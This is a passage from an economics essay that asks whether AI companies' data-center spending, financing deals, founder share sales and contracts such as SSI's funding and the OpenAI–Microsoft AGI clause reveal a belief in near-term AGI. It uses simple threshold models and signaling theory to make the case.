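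Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, so someone could expect its sales to triple in a few years without expecting AGI soon. The contracts are therefore better evidence that Anthropic expected strong demand than that it expected AGI. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030, some of it as late as 2045, so much of it pays for capacity the company expects to use over a long period.

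Anthropic bears the risk that its forecast is wrong. Kahn notes that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that its contracted future revenue was only about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic also has to buy capacity before it knows how much customers will want, 12 to 18 months ahead according to Tom's Hardware. A cloud company that rents servers to Anthropic under a take-or-pay contract is less exposed to a fall in demand for AI, as long as Anthropic can pay.

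The prospectus contains more direct evidence of what Anthropic expects. According to the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic was raising money, but a warning that the business may fail unless it reaches a difficult technical goal could also put investors off, so it deserves more weight than a prediction in an interview.

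### Limited liability

A company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they put in but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the firm in the base case borrows most of the 100, a skeptic may be willing to build.

Suppose the firm puts in 10 of its own money and borrows 90 at par and without interest, with the data center as the lenders' only security. If AGI arrives early, the data center returns 400, and the firm repays 90 and keeps 310. If AGI comes late, the lenders take the 20 that the data center returns, and the firm loses its 10. The firm breaks even if its conviction is 10/310, or about 3%. The skeptic, who refused to build with only its own money, now expects to receive 0.05 × 310, or 15.5, for its 10.

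Lenders would not accept these terms unless they were certain of early AGI, because they can lose 70 and can't gain anything. They would ask for interest, which raises the amount the firm must repay. But even lenders who took everything the data center earned would need

400p + 20(1 − p) ≥ 90

or a conviction of at least 70/380, about 18%. The table shows the lowest conviction at which each side would agree to different loans of 90.

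| Firm must repay | Firm's threshold | Lenders' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3% | 100% |
| 160 | 4% | 50% |
| 300 | 10% | 25% |
| 353 | 21% | 21% |
| 400 | never worthwhile | 18% |

When the firm and its lenders share the same view of AGI, the loan makes sense for both only if their conviction is at least 21%, the same threshold as when the firm pays for everything itself. Borrowing lowers the firm's threshold only if the lenders are more confident than the firm. Lenders with a conviction of 50% would lend 90 in return for 160, and a firm with a conviction of 5% would accept. An observer who saw the data center being built should conclude that the lenders believe in AGI, but would learn almost nothing about the firm's beliefs.

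The lenders' belief may not be about AGI either. If they expect ordinary customers to pay 95, they can expect to get their 90 back whether or not AGI arrives. They may also have a claim on the borrower's other assets. When Alphabet sells bonds, it must repay them from the earnings and assets of its whole business, so its shareholders bear the loss on a bad data center much as if Alphabet had paid cash. Limited liability matters more for companies with few other assets.

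Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how debt can also change which projects a company chooses. Suppose a firm has 100 in cash, owes 90 and gives early AGI a 5% chance. An ordinary project would certainly return 105, leaving shareholders 15 after the firm repaid its debt. The data center has an expected return of only 39, but it gives shareholders a 5% chance of keeping 310. That chance is worth 15.5 to them, so they do slightly better by gambling, while the lenders' expected repayment falls from 90 to 23.5. Economists call this risk-shifting, because shareholders keep the gains and pass most of the losses to the lenders.

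Lenders know about this temptation and charge for it or restrict by contract how the borrower may use the money. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders, since they would lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy. Risk-shifting is therefore most likely when a company is already in trouble and its shareholders have little left to lose.

As with a loan, the buyer in a take-or-pay contract still owes the money if AGI comes late, but it can't pay more than it has. In the base case, a lab that signs the contract with only 10 in assets has a threshold of 3%. The threshold rises to 12% with 40 in assets and to the full 21% with 80 or more.

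### Who would pay if Anthropic could not?

Anthropic has a great deal to lose. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Its November share sale raised about $91.6 billion more for the company before fees, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*.

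In a bad case where revenue stays at $68 billion a year, Anthropic could pay about $37 billion a year for computing out of revenue and would have to take the rest from its reserves. It would use up the $238 billion sometime in 2030, with about half of the $900.9 billion still to be paid. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic would cancel what it could and might raise more money. But it suggests that shareholders would bear most of the losses until 2030, and suppliers and lenders most of those afterward.

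Most of the shareholders' money comes from people who did not sign the contracts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had spent little of its investors' money when it promised to pay several times that amount. The new shareholders invested after most of the contracts were signed.

Leasing chips can shift risk from the company that uses them to other companies. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a separate company borrowed roughly $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The debt appears in that company's accounts instead of Anthropic's, and Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, guarantees up to $29 billion of it.

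In a larger deal in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and if it sells for less than 72.5% of what they are still owed, Broadcom covers the shortfall up to that level. For example, if the lenders are owed $100 million and can sell the equipment for only $20 million, Broadcom pays them $52.5 million, and they lose $27.5 million instead of $80 million. UA.News reports that Broadcom could lose about $43 billion.

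This guarantee makes the loan much weaker evidence that the banks believe in AGI. The guarantee is better evidence of Broadcom's belief, since Broadcom would bear nearly two thirds of the loss in that example. But Broadcom also profits from selling the equipment. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its customers in similar ways.

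According to UA.News, Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. If Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Conversion would leave Anthropic's existing shareholders with a smaller stake in the company. Whether or not it converted the notes, Broadcom would hold debt or shares in a customer that was already struggling.

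Amazon is also a supplier, an investor and a lender. Mint reports that it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, can invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. A supplier that funds a customer's purchases of its products risks less than the size of the contract suggests, since some of the money comes back as sales. The customer also risks less than the size of its commitment suggests. Adding together Anthropic's commitment to Amazon and Amazon's investment in Anthropic would count part of the same bet twice.

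The chips could lose more value than the borrowers hope. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. This lowers the late payoff L in the model, so whoever bears the loss on Google's chips needs more conviction than someone who buys Nvidia's at the same price.

### What the founders kept

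Anthropic's executives decide on its contracts, but most of the money at risk belongs to other people, so the executives' own shares may be a clue to what they believe. Hayne Leland and David Pyle showed in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977) that an owner can signal confidence in a business by keeping a large part of it. Keeping shares ties the owner's wealth to a single risky company, which an owner is more willing to accept if they know the shares are worth more than investors think.

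In a simple example, one owner has a business worth 100 and another has a business worth 200, but investors can't tell which is which. They value a business at 200 if its owner keeps a required share of it and at 100 otherwise, so an owner who sells everything receives 100. Each owner counts the risk of keeping a share s as a cost of 50s².

| Required share | Owner of the weak business ends up with | Owner of the strong business ends up with | Who keeps the share |
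|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137.5 | 187.5 | both |
| 80% | 88 | 168 | only the owner of the strong business |

The weak owner can profit from keeping half, because the other half sells for twice what it is worth. If the owner keeps 80%, selling the remaining 20% at the inflated price is not enough to make a profit, so keeping that much is a reliable signal.

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83 when the company went public, for about $280 million each. IBTimes UK puts the total at nearly $2 billion. Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his holding, so his sale is weak evidence that he doubted the company's future. According to Asianet Newsable, he still holds about 239 million shares and rights to shares, including those in trusts, which were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price.

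If a founder with $20 billion in one company sells about 1% of it, the sale is almost no evidence of what the founder believes about AGI. Anyone in that position has good reason to diversify, whatever they believe about timelines. If 90% of believers and 95% of skeptics would make such a sale, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and the sale lowers an observer's probability that the founder is a believer from 50% to 49%.

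Amodei probably didn't keep the 98.6% to retain control, because a special share with no claim on profits gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But he may not have been free to sell much more, in which case keeping it doesn't signal his beliefs. Companies that go public usually forbid insiders to sell for some months, and National Law Review counts about 23 dates or events on which Anthropic may release holders from such restrictions.

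A founder's choice to keep shares also wouldn't show a belief in AGI specifically. The shares could rise because AGI arrives or because ordinary businesses buy more AI, and a founder who expected only more business sales would still want to keep them. Overconfident executives may keep their holdings too, as Malmendier and Tate found with stock options.

The founders' sales will be more informative once the restrictions end. Steady sales of a few percent a year would look like ordinary diversification. If a founder sold half their shares as soon as they could, that would be hard to reconcile with believing that AGI is near and that Anthropic will profit from it.

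## Other reasons to spend

A data center that would lose money without AGI can still suit a skeptical firm if the firm gains something else by building it. Suppose investors, lenders and job applicants favor firms that expect AGI soon, and that passing for such a firm is worth 70 in the base case. The threshold belief falls to

p* = (100 − 70 − 20) / (400 − 20)

or about 2.6%. A skeptic with a conviction of 5% now expects 39 from the data center and 70 from its audience, which makes 109 for an outlay of 100, so it builds.

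### Investing for an audience

A careful audience would give builders the full benefit of 70 only if it thought that only believers build, and it would lower the benefit once skeptics were building too. Suppose half of all firms are believers, and the benefit is 70 multiplied by the probability, in the audience's view, that a builder is a believer. If every skeptic built, that probability would be 50% and the benefit only 35, so a skeptic would lose 26 by building. Skeptics would drop out until those still building broke even, which happens when about 15% of all skeptics build. At that point, an observer who sees a firm build should raise the probability that it is a believer from 50% to 87%.

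An audience benefit of 70 therefore weakens the signal much less than the 2.6% threshold suggests. Every skeptic would build only if a reputation for being certain of near-term AGI were worth at least 122. But if the audience is credulous and gives the full 70 to anyone who builds, every skeptic builds and the investment reveals nothing about the builder's beliefs.

The size of the benefit is hard to estimate in practice. A higher share price helps existing shareholders mainly when they or the company sell shares. If buyers in Anthropic's $91.6 billion share sale overpaid by 10% because they thought the company believed in near-term AGI, its earlier shareholders gained roughly $8 billion, a small sum compared with the $682 billion the company had unconditionally promised to pay. The benefit may even be negative, as it seems to have been when Amazon's shares fell in October 2026. If the audience's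 reaction to building leaves a firm 20 worse off, the threshold in the base case rises from 21% to 26%, and the investment is better evidence of belief than it would be if made in secret.

At other times, investors have wanted companies to invest. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) show in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* that managers who care about the current share price may make the choices investors favor, even when the managers have better information that supports a different choice.

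Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that building is the right choice. A firm that chooses correctly will be worth 100, and one that doesn't will be worth nothing. Each manager also has a private forecast that is right 80% of the time. A manager whose forecast favors waiting should conclude that waiting has a 63% chance of being right. But if every manager followed the forecast, investors would value a firm that built at 90 and a firm that waited at 63, because they already thought building was more likely to be right. A manager who wants the highest price today therefore builds regardless of the forecast. Once all managers do this, investors learn nothing from the decision and value a firm that builds at 70, which is still more than the 63 they would pay for one that waited. If the managers had followed their forecasts, their firms would have been worth 80 on average.

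Watching more firms does not necessarily help. Brandenburger and Polak find that the market's "prejudices" may prevail even when any number of informed firms face a similar decision. They also find that managers who maximize the share price use information even less efficiently than firms in ordinary herding, which seek profits and copy others because they think the others know something. If the five big spenders were maximizing their share prices in this way, an observer could learn from their agreement what investors thought, but nothing about what the companies knew.

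Managers can also spend too much even when their spending reveals what they know. In *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, Bebchuk and Stole (1993) study managers who know more about a long-run project than investors do and who care about both the short-term and long-term share price. When investors can see how much a firm invests but not how productive the investment is, these managers overinvest.

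Suppose the best investment is 60 for a weak firm and 100 for a strong one. A firm loses d²/50 if it misses its best amount by d, and being seen as strong by investors is worth 50. If the strong firm invested 100, the weak firm could copy it at a cost of 32 and come out 18 ahead. So the strong firm invests 110. Copying would now cost the weak firm 50, which cancels the gain, while the strong firm loses only 2. Investors can then tell the two apart, but the strong firm has spent 10 more than it would have for the returns alone.

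Bebchuk and Stole find that managers invest too little when investors can't see how much they invest, because cutting investment improves this year's results and nobody notices what the firm has given up. AI companies publish their capex every quarter, but outsiders can't easily judge what each data center will earn, so overinvestment is the more likely error. An observer who infers each firm's conviction directly from its budget may therefore rank the firms correctly but overestimate how convinced they all are.

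Spiegel and Wilkie (1996), in *Investment in a New Technology as a Signal of Firm Value*, examine regulated firms that invest in infrastructure and want investors to conclude that future demand will be high. They show that a separating equilibrium, in which investment distinguishes firms that expect high demand from those that don't, may require managers who are not too short-sighted. If managers care enough about today's share price, those who expect weak demand will invest in the infrastructure too.

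Sarma and colleagues warn that an audience also gives companies a reason to match their public statements to their spending, so the two can reinforce each other. A chief executive who has told investors that AGI is close would find it awkward to cut spending, and one who has already spent the money needs a forecast to justify it. Prediction markets may not provide an independent check either. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to move the prices, and that thinly traded markets on distant events are especially easy to manipulate. Their survey is also connected to the industry, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, although researchers directed and checked the work.

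### Fear of being left behind

Some executives say that building too little is riskier than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors so in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Both men were defending large budgets, so their remarks alone are weak evidence, but their reasons differ. Pichai argued that Alphabet could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business, which amounts to saying that the spending would pay off well even if advanced AI arrived late. Zuckerberg worried that superintelligence might arrive earlier than Meta had planned for, and only his reason depends on a view about advanced AI arriving soon.

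In Sequoia Capital's essay *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn asks readers to imagine that they control the world's only AI company and know that AI will matter as much as the internet. He thinks they would build slowly, waiting for some revenue, seeing how new cooling systems performed, and putting power stations in the right places before committing to several years of construction. He concludes that the debate over capex is about speed. Optimism might even be a reason for delay, because rapid progress makes data centers obsolete. Once the leading companies have clusters of 100,000 chips, they have to find other uses for their clusters of 25,000.

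The base case supports him. A believer with a conviction of 50% expects to gain 110 by building now. If it could wait until it knew whether AGI was coming and still collect the full 400, it would have a 50% chance of gaining 300, which is worth 150. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces the 400 by more than 80. So a believer that hurries may be doing so more because of its competitors than because of its timeline.

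Cahn describes the cloud companies as an oligopoly in which each expansion by Microsoft or Amazon pushes the other to expand. Shortages add to the pressure, because a company that doesn't buy land and power now may lose them to a competitor. He suggests that overbuilding can also be a rational defense, since it limits competition to companies that can survive large write-offs. He also calls the spending a subsidy for startups, the kind of company he backs.

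Such a race requires little belief. Suppose two firms with established businesses are each deciding whether to build. If AGI comes early, a firm that builds alone earns 400, and if both build, each earns 200. A firm that waits while its rival builds loses 2,000 from its existing business if AGI comes early, and nothing otherwise. The cost and the late payoff are the same as in the base case. The table shows the expected profit or loss of a firm with a conviction of 5%.

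| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0 | −100 |
| Firm builds | −61 | −71 |

The skeptic waits if its rival waits, but builds if its rival builds, because an expected loss of 71 is better than one of 100. Two skeptics can therefore end up in either of two equilibria, one where neither builds and one where both do. If both build, each expects to lose 71, but neither can gain by stopping alone.

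The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A skeptic builds if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to build. A believer with a conviction of 50% builds whatever its rival does, so a skeptic that knows its rival is a believer will build too. One believer can therefore lead a whole industry of skeptics to spend. This could even happen without any believers, if each firm wrongly thinks the others are believers.

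Rivalry is among the reasons Sarma and colleagues give for caution about the signal, but there is a good reply. A firm that was certain AGI was far off would have no reason to fear a rival's AGI, so its spending still shows that it takes the possibility seriously. The game shows how seriously. When the rival builds, the threshold belief is

p* = (100 − 20) / (200 − 20 + D)

where D is what the firm would lose from its existing business if early AGI found it unprepared.

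| Loss from being left behind, D | Threshold p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 500 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 8,000 | 1.0% |

The reply is correct, because the threshold never reaches zero, but building may still reveal very little about a firm's conviction. When D is 2,000, a firm needs a conviction of only 3.7% to build out of fear. In the earlier example of 100 firms with convictions between 5% and 50%, seeing one build doubled the observer's estimate of its conviction to 31%. If each of those firms faces a rival that is building, all 100 build, and the estimate stays at 15.5%.

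The reply also fails if the firm fears a rival's ordinary AI. If waiting would cost it 80 or more even without AGI, it should build even if it has no belief in AGI. Such a loss is easy to imagine. Amazon would lose about $80 billion over eleven years, before discounting, if better-equipped competitors took a tenth of its cloud division's current income. An observer can't infer a belief in AGI from a defensive investment without knowing what the company is defending itself against.

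### Cheap capital

Optimistic investors can also make building attractive to managers who don't share their optimism. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models how this happens. His paper, which he revised in June 2026, relies on a measure called Tobin's q: the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If q is 1.3, investors value a data center that costs 100 at 130, so a company can profit by building one and selling shares in it. Caballero assumes that capital grows according to

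growth rate = ψ log q − δ

where δ is the rate of depreciation and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. The equation has no term for what managers privately think of AGI.

The boom in his model starts when investors overestimate the return on capital. They bid up q, and companies build faster. As the extra return fails to appear, the investors revise their estimate downward:

xₜ = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

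Here x is the amount by which their expected return exceeds the true one, and h₀ is their initial rate of learning. If x₀ is 10 percentage points and h₀ is 0.5 a year, x falls to 5 points after two years and 2 points after eight. Optimism that persists therefore has a larger effect than stronger optimism that soon fades.

Share prices eventually have to fall, but the boom can leave behind a large stock of AI capital. AI capital does work that people used to do, which shifts income toward the owners of capital. In the model, these owners save more as they become richer, which lowers the return needed to sustain that stock. The economy keeps the capital if companies have built enough before the optimism fades; otherwise the boom collapses. Caballero describes his figures as illustrative, so the model doesn't show which outcome is more likely now.

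Capital in this boom is cheap because share prices are high. But interest rates rise as companies compete for funds, so someone looking only at the cost of borrowing might conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

In the base case, investors with a conviction of 50% would value the data center at 210. A skeptical firm could put it in a separate company, sell 48% of the shares to raise the 100 it needs, and keep the other 52%. The firm thinks the data center is worth only 39, but even at that value its stake is worth about 20, and it has paid nothing. When prices are this high, as when lenders are generous, the investment reveals the beliefs of the people who provided the money. Even those beliefs may not concern AGI, since Caballero's investors expect high returns on AI capital and could do so for any reason.

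An investment boom can last even when investors make no mistakes. *Information manipulation and rational investment booms and busts* (Kumar and Langberg, 2013) models outsiders who reason correctly but are uncertain how productive both the industry and the individual firm are, and insiders who choose what to disclose. The model can produce persistent investment booms when the conflict of interest between the two groups is large enough.

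If cheap capital explains AI spending, spending should fall some time after share prices fall. Amazon and Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027 after their shares fell in October, but they had already signed many of the contracts, so too little time has passed to settle the question. If share prices stayed low for two years while budgets kept growing, cheap capital would be a much less convincing explanation.

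A company with more cash than good projects may invest for lack of alternatives. Sarma and colleagues point out that the scale of the spending may then reflect the structure of the market as much as informed conviction. In the model, C is the value of the money in its next best use. If the best alternative use of 100 would return only 60, the threshold falls from 21% to about 11%.

However, a company can give spare cash back to its shareholders, to whom it is worth the full 100. The lack of alternatives matters only if managers would rather keep the money than return it. Managers often do prefer to keep it, but this explanation fitted better when the companies had cash to spare. By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex exceeded its cash from operations and it was selling both bonds and shares, which it would not do if it only wanted somewhere to put idle money.

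### When firms differ in their motives

The motives discussed so far are stronger for some firms than for others. A lab that has to raise money every year gains more from an impressive data center than a company that can live on its profits. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes signals from senders who differ in two hidden ways: their natural action, which is what they would do with no audience to impress, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can exaggerate. For an AI firm, the natural action is the amount it would invest for the returns alone, which rises with its conviction that AGI is near.

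Suppose one firm would naturally invest 120 and has no reason to impress anyone. Another would naturally invest 80 but adds 40 because it is about to sell shares. Both spend 120, so an observer can't tell them apart. The single-crossing condition fails because a firm with less conviction may be more eager to increase its spending.

Slides for a later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple version of the sender's problem. The firm chooses its investment x to maximize

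s × (the audience's estimate of η) − (x − η)² / γ

where η is its natural investment, γ its gaming ability and s the stakes, or how much it values the audience's opinion. If each extra dollar of investment raises the audience's estimate by β, the firm does best by investing

x = η + sβγ/2

The second term is padding. It hides a firm's natural investment only because it differs between firms. If every firm padded by the same amount, the audience could subtract it and recover η exactly. A sensible audience responds by giving less credit for each dollar, which reduces the padding but doesn't eliminate it.

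The table shows where this process settles if the two traits are unrelated and the audience uses the best straight-line estimate. The left column compares how much padding would vary between firms if the audience took all spending at face value with how much natural investment varies, both measured as standard deviations.

| Spread of padding ÷ spread of natural investment | Share of the variation in natural investment that spending explains |
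|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.625 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% |

Frankel and Kartik's general result is that, as the incentive to take higher actions grows, actions reveal less about what senders would naturally do and more about their gaming ability. So the more AI firms depend on outside money, the more an observer can learn from their spending about who is good at impressing investors, and the less about who expects AGI.

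Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people see an action can make it less informative to those who could already see it. Forecasters might learn a fair amount from capex while accountants are the only others paying attention to it. If governments began to award permits or contracts to the firms that seemed closest to AGI, firms would have a new reason to inflate their capex, and the forecasters' estimates would get worse.

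Someone who both interprets the signal and rewards firms for it can reduce the error that padding causes. Suppose the ratio in the table is 2, so that a lender would normally credit a firm with 50 cents of natural investment for each extra dollar it spends. If the lender commits in advance to crediting only 42 cents, it discourages enough padding to reduce its average squared error by about 8%. This commitment is hard to keep, because once the firms have invested, the lender would be more accurate if it gave them more credit. An outside forecaster who rewards nobody cannot influence padding this way and should use the best available estimate.

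Higher stakes can make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardized test either as an assessment of their schools or to compete for places at top universities. When admission was at stake, the score gap between students from rich and poor families widened, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for the test. Yet the scores also became better predictors of how students would do at college, possibly because whatever helped them prepare also helped them there.

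The same could be true of AI firms if those with the strongest conviction are also the best at raising money, perhaps because they attract investors who agree with them. Padding would then rise with conviction, and a large budget would still suggest strong conviction. The opposite is just as possible, since a lab with disappointing sales may need outside money most urgently, whatever it thinks about AGI, and so have the strongest motive to build something impressive.

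## Investments that a firm expecting late AGI would refuse

A skeptic could make most of the investments described so far, because ordinary customers, lenders, audiences or fear of rivals would make up for its doubts about AGI. An investment that a skeptic would refuse even after counting all of these would be much better evidence of belief. The model implies five conditions for one:

1. It returns little if AGI comes late.
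2. Its payoff depends on AGI arriving by a particular date.
3. The people who decide on it bear the loss.
4. Audiences do not repay its cost.
5. A firm that expects early AGI would still accept it.

Failing a single condition can keep an investment from signaling belief in near-term AGI. In the earlier examples, any one of strong ordinary sales, confident lenders or an admiring audience was enough for a firm expecting late AGI to build anyway. An observer should therefore judge an investment by the condition it meets least well.

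A firm that expects late AGI may still buy an asset that pays off when AGI arrives, unless the payoff has a deadline. Suppose a firm can pay 100 at the end of 2026 for an asset that returns 400 whenever AGI arrives. At the 15% annual return that Wachter and Wachter assume, 400 at the end of 2028 is worth about 302 at the time of purchase, and 400 at the end of 2035 is worth about 114, so a firm certain of AGI in 2028 and a firm certain of AGI in 2035 would both buy the asset. If the right to the 400 expired at the end of 2030, only the firm expecting AGI in 2028 would buy it.

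The last condition rules out investments so unattractive that even believers refuse them. It is enough that some believers accept.

### Why a moderate prize separates best

A firm's possible gain from an investment is E + B − C, and its possible loss is C − B − L. Under the threshold rule, a firm invests when its odds of early AGI, p/(1 − p), are at least the ratio of loss to gain. The skeptic's 5% conviction gives odds of 1 to 19, and the believer's 50% gives odds of 1 to 1. The believer therefore invests and the skeptic refuses when the gain is at least as large as the loss but less than 19 times as large.

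An outside observer can only estimate the gain, so the inference is safest when the prize is well inside that range. In the base case the gain is 300 and the loss 80, a ratio of 3.75. The investment would still separate the two firms if the true gain were five times the observer's estimate, or less than a third of it. If E were 1,500, the ratio would be 17.5, and the skeptic would also build if the true gain were just 9% above the estimate. The ratio that leaves the most room for error in both directions is the square root of 19, or about 4.4.

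Finer distinctions between firms' beliefs require a smaller prize. The gain has to be between 1 and 2.3 times the loss for a firm that puts the chance of near-term AGI at 50% to accept an investment that a firm at 30% would refuse. Nobody can set the value of AGI within that range, but two parties can write a contract that pays a stated amount if AGI arrives, so anyone who reads it knows the prize.

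### A company with nothing to sell

A company that refuses to sell anything until it has built superintelligence seems to have no payoff if AGI arrives late. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in 2024. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product" and describes a business model that protects its work from short-term commercial pressures. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, SSI said it would release no products before it had AI that could outperform experts in nearly all fields.

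Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $30 billion the next year, when it had about 20 employees. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put SSI's value at about $32 billion in July 2026, although the company had shown no product or public demonstration in two years. By August it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

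SSI gives up less by not selling a product than it seems to. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company with a product needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and that SSI's rivals use much of their computing to serve customers. A small research company avoids those costs, so it gives up only the profit on a product, which might have been negative for years. Sutskever also said that selling products draws a company into a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. That could be a good reason to stay out of the market even for someone who thought superintelligence was fifteen years away.

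SSI's investors would not necessarily lose everything if superintelligence came late, because a team that a rich rival wants has resale value. i-SCOOP reports that Meta tried and failed to buy the company before hiring SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in July 2025. Suppose an investor buys in at a valuation of 30, and SSI would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The investor must believe that success is at least 30% likely to expect to break even. If a buyer would still pay 20 after a failure, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

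Most investors in SSI probably have a larger success in mind. If superintelligence would make the company worth $1 trillion, an investor who paid $30 billion for all of it would break even on average with a 3% chance of success, ignoring delay and later share issues. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm had not invested, described the bet similarly, telling the Journal that it was "super-high risk" but might change the world. Venture capitalists also spread their money over many companies and expect most to fail. Their funding of SSI is therefore weak evidence that they think superintelligence is likely, and weaker evidence that they think it is near.

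#### What the founders stand to lose

The founders decide how to spend their investors' money, so what they personally give up is mainly what they could have earned elsewhere or by selling the company. If they turned Meta down, that was a better signal than any amount of spending with investors' money.

Suppose a buyer offers $32 billion for SSI, which would be worth $100 billion as an independent company with superintelligence and $5 billion without it. Whatever his share of the company, a founder should refuse only if the probability of success is at least about 28%. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion instead, the threshold falls below 3%. A founder might also refuse because he wants to keep control of how the technology is made safe. Gross's departure is no easier to interpret, since people change employers for many reasons.

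Investors may reward founders for having no product. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the columnist Matt Levine with the observation that a company full of talented AI researchers makes money because people give it money. The post adds that investors can judge a company by its revenue once it has some, which a company without a product avoids. SSI does not seek public attention. It discourages employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and job candidates put their phones in a signal-blocking cage. But its funding depends on a small number of investors, and secrecy may even impress them.

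#### A long forecast and an uncertain plan

SSI, perhaps the purest bet on superintelligence, fails the condition about dates most clearly. *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI's future* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sutskever, SSI's chief executive, predicted that AI able to learn as well as people or better would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. His timeline therefore may not be short.

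SSI can also operate for years without revenue, so a bet on it doesn't depend on AGI arriving by any particular date. If SSI had spent $500 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, the $3 billion it had raised by the time of the interview would have lasted until 2031, and it has since raised more.

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because timelines might turn out to be long and because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He also said he would release the technology gradually even under the original plan.

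In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to new systems that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. The joint announcement still described SSI as having one goal and one product, but a month later Globes reported that the company might be about to unveil a product. A release would be only weak evidence that Sutskever's timeline has lengthened. Suppose the probability of a release is 80% if he has come to expect a long wait and 50% if he has not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so a release would raise the probability that he expects a long wait from 50% to only 62%.

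Nvidia saw SSI's secret research before investing, so its investment is better informed than most. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the deal is worth billions of dollars. But Nvidia, like Amazon with Anthropic, may get some of the money back as sales. Good research results would also justify the investment whether Nvidia expected them to lead to superintelligence in 2029 or 2039.

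### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose terms would change when OpenAI reached AGI. Such a clause works like a bet, because it transfers something valuable from Microsoft to OpenAI if AGI arrives while the contract lasts. The more strongly OpenAI believes in near-term AGI, the more it should be willing to give up to keep the clause. If Microsoft thinks AGI is remote, it should agree to the clause for little in return.

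The table shows how the clause changed.

| Agreement | What AGI would have changed | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue, but Microsoft's license to models and products ran to 2032 either way | An independent panel, after OpenAI declared AGI |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody |

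The meaning of AGI in the contract was also uncertain. OpenAI publicly defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define it financially, as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. A company could expect to reach that figure by selling ordinary AI, so valuing the clause would not show that it believed in AGI as researchers understand it.

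On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison (2026), who compared the February and April statements, interpreted the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyzes the company for its customers, interpreted it the same way.

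#### What the bargaining revealed

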